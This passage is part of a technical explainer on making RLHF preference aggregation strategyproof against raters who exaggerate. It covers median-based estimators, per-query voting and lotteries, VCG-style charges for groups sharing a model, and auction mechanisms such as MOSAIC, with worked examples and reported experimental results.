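| 400 | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 1.3 |

The first row roughly matches the InstructGPT project. If its 40 raters had shared the 33,000 prompts equally, each would have made about 5,000 to 30,000 pairwise choices.

These figures show only how the bounds change, because they omit constants that can be large. One of these constants is at least 4 and grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. It is about 22 if rewards can range from -3 to 3. Raters with such strong preferences nearly always pick the same response, so their choices reveal little about how much they prefer it.

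With ten times as many raters, each rater has to label 100 times as many comparisons to keep the loss from estimation error constant, so the total number of labels rises 1,000-fold. The true requirement is probably lower. The proof replaces the estimated weights with the true ones, one rater at a time, and adds up the k possible changes in the median, even though the median can't move further in total than the largest change in any single report.

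The number of features also matters. If the developer used as features the 4,096 numbers with which a language model might represent a response internally, √(d/n) would be 0.64 instead of 0.03 for 10,000 comparisons.

### What a median leaves out

The loss from using the median doesn't always shrink as the number of raters grows. The March 2025 version of the proof relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around the mean, but it can fail if they are skewed.

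The earlier group of 100 raters is a counterexample. Suppose x and y are described by one feature, which is 1 for x and 0 for y, and 73 raters give it a weight of 0.1 while 27 give it a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the model learns x, but the mean is about −0.2, so y would be better for the group. The loss stays at about 0.2 per rater even with a million raters in the same proportions and perfect estimates. Convergence to the optimal policy therefore needs a further condition, such as symmetry, although the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS still says that the method converges as raters and samples increase.

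Moulin's fixed votes are a partial remedy. If the developer knows from another source that supporters of y typically care ten times as much as supporters of x, adding 81 fixed votes for y reproduces the earlier quota of 91 real votes for x. The developer would need similar knowledge for every feature.

The method models each reward as a weighted sum of the features, so it can't represent a rater who likes warmth only in brief answers. The developer could add a feature for answers that are both warm and brief, but this feature can't vary independently of warmth and brevity, so the box assumption would fail.

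The developer must also know which labels came from which rater. This is easy with contractors but harder with the public. Someone with several accounts would count several times in the median, and users who occasionally press a thumbs-up button give far too few labels to estimate their weights. Groups of raters can still gain by trading votes, because the coordinate-wise median is not group strategyproof.

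On questions of fact, a median can underuse an expert's knowledge. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a simpler rule, which takes the median of raters' reported preferences for each prompt. Because this rule doesn't give full weight to a rater who is always right, its average error can stay above zero however long the process runs, even if everyone is honest.

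The March 2025 paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence of how the Pessimistic Median of MLEs would perform on a language model. A trial would need a set of features that the model can vary independently and a practical way to search all the possible medians in the third step.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

If raters give numerical scores instead of choosing between responses, a developer can adapt the median to regression. In *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) study people who each report one number and want the fitted model's prediction for their own case to be close to their true number. They mention store managers at the clothing chain Zara, who often inflated their requests for popular items because the company used those requests to forecast demand.

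Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared errors and, like a mean, gives people a reason to exaggerate. Minimising the sum of absolute errors removes that incentive, as a median does. Huang and colleagues give more weight to people for whom the model can change its prediction more easily. These weights depend only on public information. They prove that the squared error is then at most d + 1 times the least-squares minimum, where d is the number of coefficients, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. When the model is a single constant, the rule is the ordinary median and the factor is 2. With ten coefficients, the factor is 11. A suitable randomised rule lowers this to 1.83, but only if people want to minimise the expected absolute error in their own prediction. If they care about the squared error, the factor remains 11.

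This setting assumes that each person cares about only one prediction, so it doesn't fit a rater who wants to change a model's behaviour on many prompts. But Huang and colleagues cite some evidence that the choice of rule affects whether people report honestly. In a 2015 laboratory study, Perote and colleagues found more misreporting under ordinary least squares than under a strategyproof line-fitting method.

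## Voting query by query and drawing a rater by lot

With exact weights, the median rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and it works only if the model can vary every feature independently. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead take a vote on each query, a prompt with two candidate responses, so features may be linked in any way. The resulting family of strategyproof rules includes drawing a rater at random and, in a limiting case, ordinary RLHF.

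### One vector for a model's effect on everyone

As before, each response has features and each rater has one weight per feature. For each query, we subtract the second response's features from the first's and multiply the difference by p − 1/2, where p is the probability that the model gives the first response. Averaging the results over the queries that the model will face in use gives the model's impact vector, which has one number per feature. A rater's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature. It measures the rater's gain over a model that tosses a coin on every query.

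Suppose two queries come up equally often. Rater 1 cares only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). On query 1, the first response is a little briefer but much colder than the second, a difference of (1, −2). On query 2, it is much briefer and a little colder, a difference of (2, −1). Rater 1 therefore prefers the first response both times, and rater 2 prefers the second.

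| Answer to query 1 | Answer to query 2 | Impact vector | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | (0.75, −0.75) | 0 |
| Second | First | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| First | Second | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.5 |
| Second | Second | (−0.75, 0.75) | 0 |

With these weights, the first number in each vector is rater 1's welfare and the second is rater 2's.

A model that mixes its answers has an impact vector between these four, so the attainable vectors fill a parallelogram with the four as its corners. With more queries and features the shape has more sides, but it is always convex, meaning that any weighted average of two attainable vectors is also attainable. This makes searching for a good model much easier. Welfare is a complicated function of the model's weights but a linear function of the impact vector, so at least one corner attains the highest total welfare.

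Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that every vector inside the shape corresponds to one setting of the model's weights, apart from changes to the weights that affect no query. A model can only approach the corners, because the Bradley–Terry formula never gives a response a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

### Why a vote on each query is strategyproof

A developer who maximises total welfare would choose the second response on query 1 and the first on query 2, which gives each rater a welfare of 0.25. But rater 1 can claim to care three times as much about brevity, with weights (3, 0). The first response to query 1 then appears to be worth 3 to rater 1 and −2 to rater 2, so the developer chooses it, which raises rater 1's welfare to 0.75 and lowers rater 2's to −0.75.

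Voting by issues prevents this by using only the direction of each preference. The developer works out from a rater's reported weights which response the rater would choose on each query, and counts that as a vote. For each query, a rule turns the votes into a probability for each response. An extra vote for a response must never lower its probability, and a unanimous choice must always win. Within these limits, the developer can use a majority vote on one query, a two-thirds quota on another and a lottery on a third.

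Honesty is best because a rater's welfare is an average of separate terms, one per query. Each term is the rater's gain from the first response over the second, multiplied by p − 1/2. If the gain is positive, the rater wants p as high as possible, and a vote for the first response can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If the gain is negative, the rater wants p as low as possible, and a vote for the second response can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Honest weights produce the right vote on every query, so no false weights can do better. (In terms of the menu test, the others' votes fix the options available to a rater on each query, and honest weights give the rater the best of them.) Rater 1 gains nothing by exaggerating because (3, 0) produces the same votes as (1, 0).

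The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because raters can't have every possible ranking of the four models. The framework assumes that a rater who prefers the first response to query 1 does so no matter how the model answers query 2. This excludes raters who want the two answers to be consistent. The framework also gives the model only two responses to choose from on each query, whereas a real language model composes its own. With three or more responses per query, raters could again gain by lying when they vote on each query.

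Well-chosen defaults can achieve the best total. Suppose the developer uses the second response on query 1 unless both raters want the first, and the first response on query 2 unless both want the second. This rule is strategyproof and gives each rater 0.25. Like Moulin's fixed votes, it requires the developer to know from another source which response people care about more.

### Turning a lottery into one model

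A random dictatorship draws one rater with fixed probabilities and deploys the model that this rater likes best. On any query, the probability of a response is the total probability of drawing a rater who prefers it. An extra vote can only raise that probability, and a unanimous choice always wins, so random dictatorship is a form of voting by issues. Drawing a new rater for every query gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one rater for all queries.

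The odds must not depend on what raters report. In the first version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that the developer would also have to announce the odds in advance. The later version drops this requirement, since honesty is best under any fixed odds, whether or not raters know them.

Running the lottery literally would mean training a separate model for each rater and switching between them at random. But a single model can usually do the same job, because language models already choose their answers partly by chance. Suppose the developer wants to follow rater 1 with probability 75%. The model should then give the first response 75% of the time on both queries, which under the Bradley–Terry formula requires a difference in reward of 1.1. Writing b and w for the model's weights on brevity and warmth, the developer needs

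b − 2w = 1.1 and 2b − w = 1.1,

so b is about 0.37 and w about −0.37. These weights describe neither rater, since rater 1 is indifferent to warmth and rater 2 likes it. Yet a model that uses them gives both raters exactly the expected welfare they would get from the lottery.

With many more queries than features, a single model generally can't match the lottery's odds on each query. It can still match the lottery's impact vector, so every rater's average welfare is the same even though the model gives some answers more often than the lottery would and others less often. If the raters had agreed on one of the two queries in the example, the lottery would always give the response they both prefer, and a single model could only come close to that.

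### When pooled RLHF is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof in a limiting case, while Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two published RLHF methods are open to manipulation. Both results hold because they concern different ways of using the raters' labels.

Fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons makes each feature's average over the predicted choices match its average over the actual choices. A model that answers with the predicted probabilities therefore has the same impact vector as a procedure that draws one of the query's raters at random each time and copies their choice. If raters always choose the response they prefer, this procedure is a vote on each query. If each rater also supplies the same share of the labels on every query, it is a random dictatorship in which each rater's chance of being drawn equals their share.

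The result needs noise-free labels, training queries that match those in use, preferences that are linear in known features, and a model that gives responses with the frequencies its scores imply. A policy that maximises a summed reward doesn't meet the last condition. In the earlier example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, rater 1 prefers response b and rater 2 prefers response a. With noise-free labels and equal shares, a model that reproduces the label frequencies gives each response half the time. Rater 1 already always votes for b, so no lie can make b more frequent. Pessimistic Social Welfare instead estimates how strongly each rater feels and always gives the response with the higher total. A modest exaggeration by rater 1 can then make the model always give b when it would otherwise never do so. The method also relies on noisy labels, because a rater who always picks the preferred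 response reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't usually reproduce label frequencies either. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two responses that 51% and 49% of raters prefer. A policy that maximises reward without any penalty gives the majority's response every time. With the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model, the result depends on that model and on the size of the penalty. A formula in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives these figures for the same split:

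| Initial chance of the majority's response | Weight of the penalty | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 14% |

Only the first row reproduces the raters' split. According to the same survey, many developers also replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, which discards the frequencies.

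Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that rewards varied answers and, in theory, makes the policy match the reward model's frequencies exactly. When they trained Llama-2-7B with a version of it, a measure of the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. A developer would therefore have to aim for the limiting case, which does not describe how companies train models now.

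### Noisy labels

Noise in people's answers is the other obstacle. In one of the datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and they changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated questions.

If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, pooled RLHF is not strategyproof, even when the other three conditions hold. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater in this model always gains by answering as if they felt more strongly, so no report is best.

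They also limit how far noise can move pooled RLHF from the lottery. Let A be the average length of the feature differences, m a rater's closest call (the smallest difference in reward they see on any query) and η the precision of the labels, which multiplies every difference in reward when raters choose. The distance between the two impact vectors is at most

A × (the average of e^(−ηm) over raters, weighted by their shares of the labels).

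For the query with responses a and b, where the closest calls are 0.25 for rater 1 and 0.5 for rater 2, this works out as follows:

| Precision η | How often an honest rater 1 picks b | Rater 1's gain from always picking b | Limit on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.055 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.0008 | 0.002 |

At a precision of 1, the limit is of little use, since no two models in this example can be more than 0.56 apart. It becomes informative only when raters are nearly certain of their choices. A single pair of responses that a rater likes almost equally also weakens it greatly. If a rater's smallest difference in reward is 0.01, the precision has to reach about 460 before e^(−ηm) falls to 1%, and among thousands of queries some differences will be that small. The limit is probably too pessimistic here, because a rater has little to gain from lying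 about such a pair.

### What a lottery costs

In the example with two queries, each rater's favourite model gives that rater 0.75 and the other −0.75, so a lottery between the raters yields a total of zero whatever the odds. The best possible total is 0.5, from the compromise that gives each rater 0.25, and both raters would prefer this compromise to a lottery with even odds. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the attainable impact vectors span at least two dimensions and more than one rater counts towards welfare, then for any odds there are preferences under which a lottery achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total.

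This does not contradict the 1/k result, because the two use different reward scales. Following any one of k raters guarantees at least 1/k of the best total when everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead set zero at a coin toss, so one rater's gain can cancel another's loss. Suppose we give each rater 0 for their worst attainable model and 1 for their best. The lottery's total is then 1, because the drawn rater gets 1 and the other gets 0. The compromise gives each rater 2/3, for a total of 4/3. The lottery now achieves 75% of the best total, above the guaranteed 50%, although the models and the raters' preferences are the same.

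A scale from 0 to 1 also treats everyone's preferences as equally strong. Suppose 99 raters gain 1 each from x rather than y, while one rater loses 1,000. In total, y is better by 901, but drawing a rater with equal odds chooses x 99% of the time. On the 0-to-1 scale, the last rater's loss counts as 1, so x is the better response and the lottery achieves 99% of the best total. The 1/k guarantee is therefore reassuring only to someone who thinks each rater's range should count equally.

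The loss is small if raters want similar things. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it is at most proportional to the average distance between the raters' weights and the group's mean weights.

### Tests on four datasets

To see how large the loss might be in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from four sets of real choices. They compared an equal-odds lottery to the model with the highest total welfare.

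The largest set of chatbot preferences came from Community Alignment, which contains more than 200,000 judgements by over 3,000 people in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that the median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so there is more data for estimating each person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 people with at least 20 responses and described each chatbot answer by 15 features. The other datasets cover kidney allocation, trolley problems from the Moral Machine website, and choices by 19 people involved in a food charity about who should receive donations.

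| Dataset | Welfare lost by the lottery | Average size of the majority | Accuracy in predicting a person's other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 80% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 76% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 70.5% | 60.1% |

The loss rises as majorities shrink, but is lower than you would expect from the size of the majorities alone. If every query mattered equally and the majority always favoured the response with the higher total, an average majority of 80% would mean a loss of 40%, because the minority's 20% would cancel part of the majority's 80%, leaving 60%. The measured loss for Community Alignment is 26%, so people there must agree more on the queries where the group has more to gain.

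The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. The estimated weights correctly predicted only 60% of people's other choices, not much better than guessing. Errors in the weights can make people look more divided than they are, which would exaggerate the loss. Allowing for more complicated preferences made little difference. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features, treating preferences as linear reduced welfare by between 0.9% and 4%.

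The tests compare a strategyproof rule with an ideal rule that assumes honest reports. Nobody in them had a reason to lie, so they don't show how much welfare the ideal rule would lose if people exaggerated. If lying would reduce welfare by less than 26%, a developer training a chatbot on such preferences would do better to use the ideal rule and tolerate the lies. Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote in the first version that misreporting is not a major issue for present chatbots, though they expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. The tests also leave out majority voting on each query, which is strategyproof too and might lose less welfare than a lottery where majorities are large.

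Some people in the Community Alignment data did worse than they would have under a coin toss, both with the lottery and with the model that maximised total welfare. At high precision, though, welfare varied less from person to person under the lottery. A developer can avoid the worst outcomes by maximising total welfare subject to a minimum for each person, but this rule again depends on how strongly people say they feel, so it gives them a reason to exaggerate.

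### Inconsistent answers and fringe views

A model that follows a lottery may answer the same question differently on different days. This matters little for a chatbot's tone, but a hospital could hardly give two patients in identical circumstances different priority for a kidney because the system had drawn different raters. Drawing one rater for all queries would make the system consistent, but it would give that person complete control. In the example, rater 1 would then get either 0.75 or −0.75 permanently, whereas with a new draw for each query, gains and losses would largely even out. The two methods are equivalent in the framework because it measures only average welfare, but they would not be equivalent to someone who dislikes risk or values consistency for its own sake.

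Fringe views are a more serious difficulty. If one rater in 100 wants a chatbot to endorse a conspiracy theory, a lottery with equal odds gives that rater's answer to about one user in 100. A partial defence is that the lottery preserves the proportions of raters' preferences, which can be informative. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90% to 10% split means something quite different from 20% to 80%. A model that always gives the majority's answer would hide these proportions. This defence works for matters of taste, but it doesn't justify giving false or dangerous answers.

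A developer can exclude such answers before the vote. Raters still have no reason to lie about the remaining responses, provided the exclusions don't depend on their reports. On queries where a small minority should have no say, the developer can use a majority vote or a quota instead of a lottery. Whoever makes these choices has a good deal of power. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that pooled RLHF already involves a similar choice, since a company implicitly sets the odds when it decides who supplies the labels.

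Another kind of lottery gives majorities more weight. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose choosing the odds so that no alternative would win a majority of comparisons against the lottery's answer on average. If one response beats every other in head-to-head votes, it always wins, and fringe responses get nothing. In the earlier election with 23 voters, where the majorities formed a cycle, the two lotteries give these odds:

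| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Maximal lottery after one voter lies | 11% | 78% | 11% |

The last row shows why a maximal lottery is not strategyproof. One of the nine voters who rank B first, C second and A last pretends to prefer C to B. This narrows B's lead over C, which reduces A's probability of winning, and most of the probability A loses goes to B. The voter's favourite becomes more likely to win and their least-liked option less likely. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would have moved only one twenty-third of the probability from B to C.

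## Charging participants for their influence on the model

Participants exaggerate because they face no penalty for it. If the developer can charge money, it can make each participant pay for the loss that their report causes the others. With that charge, choosing the model with the highest total reward is strategyproof, so the developer can take account of how strongly people feel.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge

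The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is named after three economists whose papers appeared between 1961 and 1973. The developer chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays the difference between the highest total everyone else could have had without that participant and the total everyone else gets under the chosen outcome. This payment is zero if the participant's report didn't change the outcome.

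Write r_j(x) for participant j's reported reward from outcome x, and x* for the chosen outcome. With the sums running over everyone except participant i,

charge to i = max over x of Σ r_j(x) − Σ r_j(x*).

If i's true reward is u_i, the charge leaves i with

u_i(x*) + Σ r_j(x*) − max over x of Σ r_j(x).

Participant i's report cannot affect the last term, so i wants x* to maximise u_i plus the others' reports. The developer chooses x* to maximise r_i plus the others' reports. If i reports honestly, r_i equals u_i and the two objectives are the same, whatever the others report. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy.

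In the two-rater example, rater 1 cared only about brevity and gained by pretending to dislike warmth. The charge removes the gain:

| Rater 1's report | Winner | Rater 1's reward | Charge | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1, 0) | a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Misreport (1, −1) | b | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Because of the lie, rater 2 loses the 1/2 they would have had from a, so rater 1 pays 1/2. In terms of the menu test, rater 2's report sets a price for each response. Rater 1 can have a for nothing or b for 1/2, and gets the better deal by reporting honestly.

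The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that participants could rank the outcomes in any order. It doesn't apply here because an outcome now consists of a model and a payment, and everybody prefers to pay less for the same model. The proof for the payment scheme assumes that utility equals reward minus payment. This form of utility, called quasi-linear, implies that a dollar is worth the same to a participant however much they have already paid.

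### Which rules a charge can support

The developer can give participants different weights and still make honesty dominant. It can also subtract a fixed amount from the score of each outcome, for instance to protect a default. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, call the resulting rules affine maximisers. They choose the outcome x with the highest value of

Σ λ_i r_i(x) − κ(x),

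where λ_i is participant i's weight and κ(x) is the fixed amount for x. The charge becomes the weighted loss to the others, including any change in κ, divided by the participant's own weight.

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that affine maximisers are the only deterministic rules that charges can make strategyproof, if there are at least three outcomes, each of them wins for some reports, and participants may value each outcome at any number. His theorem is the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for settings with money, and it is much less restrictive. A dictatorship is the special case of an affine maximiser in which one participant has all the weight.

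Other rules become possible when values have limits, as normalised rewards do. Mishra and Sen give an example with two people, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. The rule mostly follows an affine formula, but c wins if person 1 prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and person 2 prefers b to c by at least 0.5, even when b has the higher total. Suitable payments make this rule strategyproof too. Mishra and Sen show that such exceptions disappear if the rule treats all outcomes alike and each person's values can lie anywhere in an open interval. Rewards that must add up to 1 do not meet the interval condition, so Roberts' theorem doesn't settle which training rules charges can make strategyproof.

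### A charge for groups that share a model

Sun and colleagues build their mechanism on an affine maximiser. The groups still share one language model, but each now reports its size as well as its rewards. The company multiplies each group's expected reward by the group's size, adds up the results, and subtracts the penalty for drifting from the initial model. This penalty serves as the κ term.

Let w_j be group j's reported size, v_j(θ) its expected reward per member from model θ, D(θ) the penalty and θ* the trained model. With the sums again leaving out group i,

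charge to i = max over θ of [Σ w_j v_j(θ) − D(θ)] − [Σ w_j v_j(θ*) − D(θ*)].

The proof is the same as for VCG, with the penalty treated as one more participant who always reports honestly. The proof covers lies about size as well as rewards.

In the earlier example with three responses, group 1 had rewards (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and reported (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The formula gives these results:

| Group 1's report | Expected reward | Charge | Remainder |
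|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Misreport | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Sun and colleagues prove that an honest group never ends up below zero. The formula also guarantees the stronger result that an honest group always does at least as well as it would have with a model trained without that group. Here, group 1 keeps 0.27 after paying, more than the 0.22 that the model trained without it would be worth to it.

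The company has little freedom to choose a different charge. For training rules that respond smoothly to reports, including those with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, any two charges that make honest reporting a dominant strategy differ only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect. If the company also refuses to pay groups, it must charge at least the amount the formula gives. And if honest groups must never end up with negative utility after the charge, in some cases it can charge almost nothing above that amount.

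Proving this took some care because group sizes are whole numbers, so one report can't always change gradually into another. Sun and colleagues handle the jumps between sizes by using a group that likes all responses equally. Such a group has no effect on training whatever size it claims, so its reports link those for different sizes.

The mechanism also tolerates some error in the rewards. If the rewards the company uses differ from the reported ones by at most ε on every response, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its rewards. With ε at 0.01, the bound is 0.02 per member. That guarantees very little when rewards must add up to 1 across thousands of possible responses, because the average reward is then below 0.001.

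### Why the charge does not work for fairness objectives

The charge requires an objective that is a sum, so that the company can separate one group's part from the rest. It therefore doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group, or for Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards. Sun and colleagues leave open whether some other charge would work in these cases. They note that a suitable charge exists exactly when the training rule satisfies a condition called cycle monotonicity, which is hard to check.

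A small example is enough to show that both objectives can fail it. Rater 2 values response a at 0.5 and b at 0.2, and rater 1 has one of two types:

| Rater 1's type | Value of a | Value of b | MaxMin picks | Nash welfare picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.5 | b | b |
| Strong | 0.4 | 0.9 | a | a |

The strong type prefers b by 0.5 and the mild type by 0.4, yet the mild type gets b and the strong type gets a. Any strategyproof charge must set an extra price for b that depends only on rater 2's report. The mild type will report honestly only if that price is at most 0.4, and the strong type only if it is at least 0.5, so no price keeps both honest. Letting the model mix the two responses doesn't help. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore can't rely on charges to keep reports honest, at least when rewards can take any values between 0 and 1.

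### Tests on a language model

Sun and colleagues also applied the charge in their Llama-2 7B experiments, where group 1 had gained by overstating its size or subtracting some of group 2's reward from its own. The two groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. In every case, group 1's utility with the charge was highest when it reported honestly.

A further simulation had three groups of 4, 5 and 3 members, who valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. Group 1 overstated its size:

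| Claimed size as a multiple of the truth | Group 1's reward | Charge | Remainder | Welfare of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

The table shows that group 1 could nearly quadruple its own reward by tripling its claimed size, while total welfare fell by over 40%. The finding that honesty is best is less informative, because it follows from the theorem whenever the company finds the best model. The researchers could find the best model because they chose from a short list of blended models.

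### One more training run per group

To calculate a group's charge, the company has to know how well the others would have done without it. Strictly, that takes one extra training run for each group, so a model for three departments would need four runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The company can compare the final model with the intermediate versions it saved during the main run. This needs no further training. But those versions depend on the group's own report, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best, though working out a profitable lie would be difficult.
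- It can train a model without the group and stop early. Honesty remains dominant, because the group's report has no influence on that model. But the charge may turn out negative, in which case the company pays the group.

Neither shortcut deals with errors in the main run. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) reject VCG for language models because VCG guarantees honesty only if the developer finds the exact optimum, and finding it among all possible texts is infeasible.

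In the two-rater example, suppose training finds response a only when its total is at least 0.3 ahead, and otherwise produces b. With honest reports, a is ahead by 0.25, so training produces b and rater 2 gets nothing. If rater 2 claims to care 20% more about warmth, the lead grows to 0.35 and training finds a. Rater 2 then gets 1/2 and pays 1/4, so lying leaves rater 2 better off.

### Auctions over a chatbot's answers

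Soumalias and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing from a short list. In their mechanism, MOSAIC, advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's answer to a user. A language model writes several candidate replies, and each advertiser reports a reward for each. The platform then draws one at random, favoring replies that have a higher total reward and that its ordinary model would have been more likely to write. As the number of candidates grows, the odds of drawing each reply approach those of an ideally trained model, without any training.

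Let q_j be the chance that candidate j would have had if advertiser i had taken no part, and let τ set how closely the platform keeps to its ordinary model. The charge leaves an honest advertiser with an expected utility of

τ × log(Σ q_j × exp(r_i(j)/τ)),

where the sum runs over the candidates. Honesty is dominant however few candidates there are, because the platform calculates the best odds for that list exactly. Soumalias and colleagues present the charge as an alternative to VCG. For a fixed list, though, it is the affine-maximiser charge again: in the example with three responses, both formulas leave group 1 with 0.27.

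The experiments on MOSAIC used 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers and repeated with 25 random seeds. With 20 candidate replies, the final replies came close to the estimated ideal and took about as much computation as five ordinary queries. The results depended heavily on the model that wrote the candidates. When that model was given short descriptions of the advertisers, four candidates gave better results than 20 written without the descriptions, since a chatbot rarely mentions particular brands unprompted.

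Advertisers can still lose by taking part, because a reply may be worse for them than the ordinary model's, which counts as a negative reward. MOSAIC guarantees only that an advertiser with no negative rewards for any candidate reply can expect not to lose. An advertiser that stays out can also lose, because the reply may then favour a competitor. Groups that share a trained model are in the same position, since the model affects them whether or not they helped shape it.

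### Ratings and comparisons

Most raters can't report a reward for every response. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead ask each rater for a probability distribution over the possible answers. One of their pooling rules takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, then rescales these to sum to 1. If one rater's true opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and all the others report (0.2, 0.8), the pooled opinion is (0.33, 0.67) when the first rater reports truthfully. By reporting (0.87, 0.13) instead, the first rater can move the pooled opinion to (0.6, 0.4).

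To prevent this, Park and colleagues choose the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from the raters' reports, and charge each rater for the extra distance they impose on the others. The same idea rescues the mean. Take the five users who rated how formal a chatbot should be, and suppose each user's loss is the squared distance between the result and their ideal. Four of them report 2, 4, 5 and 9, and the fifth wants a 6:

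| Fifth user's report | Mean | Own loss | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 5.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Such charges are easy to compute because they depend on the pooled opinion and don't require retraining a model. However, Park and colleagues assume that everyone's loss follows the same formula. If the fifth user cared ten times as much as the formula implies, their best report would be about 8.6. The charge is only right if the developer knows both what someone wants and what they would pay for it, and a rating shows only what they want.

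In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) calculate charges from pairwise comparisons. Their main application is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their consumption. The households compare possible schedules, and the operator uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate what each schedule costs them. With high probability, the most a household can gain by lying is roughly proportional to d/√K, where d is the number of features and K is the number of comparisons, so collecting a hundred times as many comparisons cuts the possible gain to about a tenth.

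This bound has two advantages over the one for the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It covers any pattern of false answers, including patterns that no honest household would produce, and it doesn't require the features to vary independently. But Landolt and colleagues assume the operator knows how consistently people choose. For example, if the operator knows that people pick the cheaper schedule 73% of the time when the cost difference is one dollar, it can convert choices into dollars. If it has the wrong percentage, it will get the charges wrong.

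### Balancing the budget

In the two-rater example, if both raters are honest, rater 1 pays nothing and rater 2 pays 1/4, because rater 1 gets 1/2 from a but would have gotten 3/4 from b. The developer can't simply give this money to rater 1. If it did, rater 1 could claim to care almost twice as much about brevity. Response a would still win, but rater 2's charge would rise to almost 1/2, and rater 1 would receive it.

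The version of VCG described here never runs a deficit, as *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) notes, but it usually leaves a surplus. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1979 that no mechanism can always choose the outcome with the highest total value, make honesty a dominant strategy and have payments that add up to zero. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) describes the usual solution, which is to require honesty only in equilibrium. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, found a mechanism of this kind, also in 1979. Each participant's payment depends on the expected effect of their report on the others, given the prior, rather than its actual effect.

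For example, a company might be deciding whether a shared model should make jokes. Rater 1 would gain 1 or 3 from jokes, and rater 2 would lose 2 or 4, with the two amounts equally likely for each rater. Jokes are worth having only if the gain is 3 and the loss is 2. Without payments, rater 1 would always claim 3 and rater 2 would always claim 4.

Under the expected-externality mechanism, all the money passes between the two raters. Rater 1's claim of 3 leads to jokes half the time, and rater 2 loses 2 when it does, so rater 1 pays rater 2 the average loss of 1. Rater 2's claim of 2 allows jokes half the time, and rater 1 gains 3 when it does, so rater 1 also pays rater 2 the average gain of 1.5.

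| True type | Result of honesty | Result of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 gains 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Rater 1 gains 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 2 loses 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 2 loses 4 | 0 | −0.5 |

(The figures are averages and leave out the payment triggered by the other rater's report, which is the same in both columns.)

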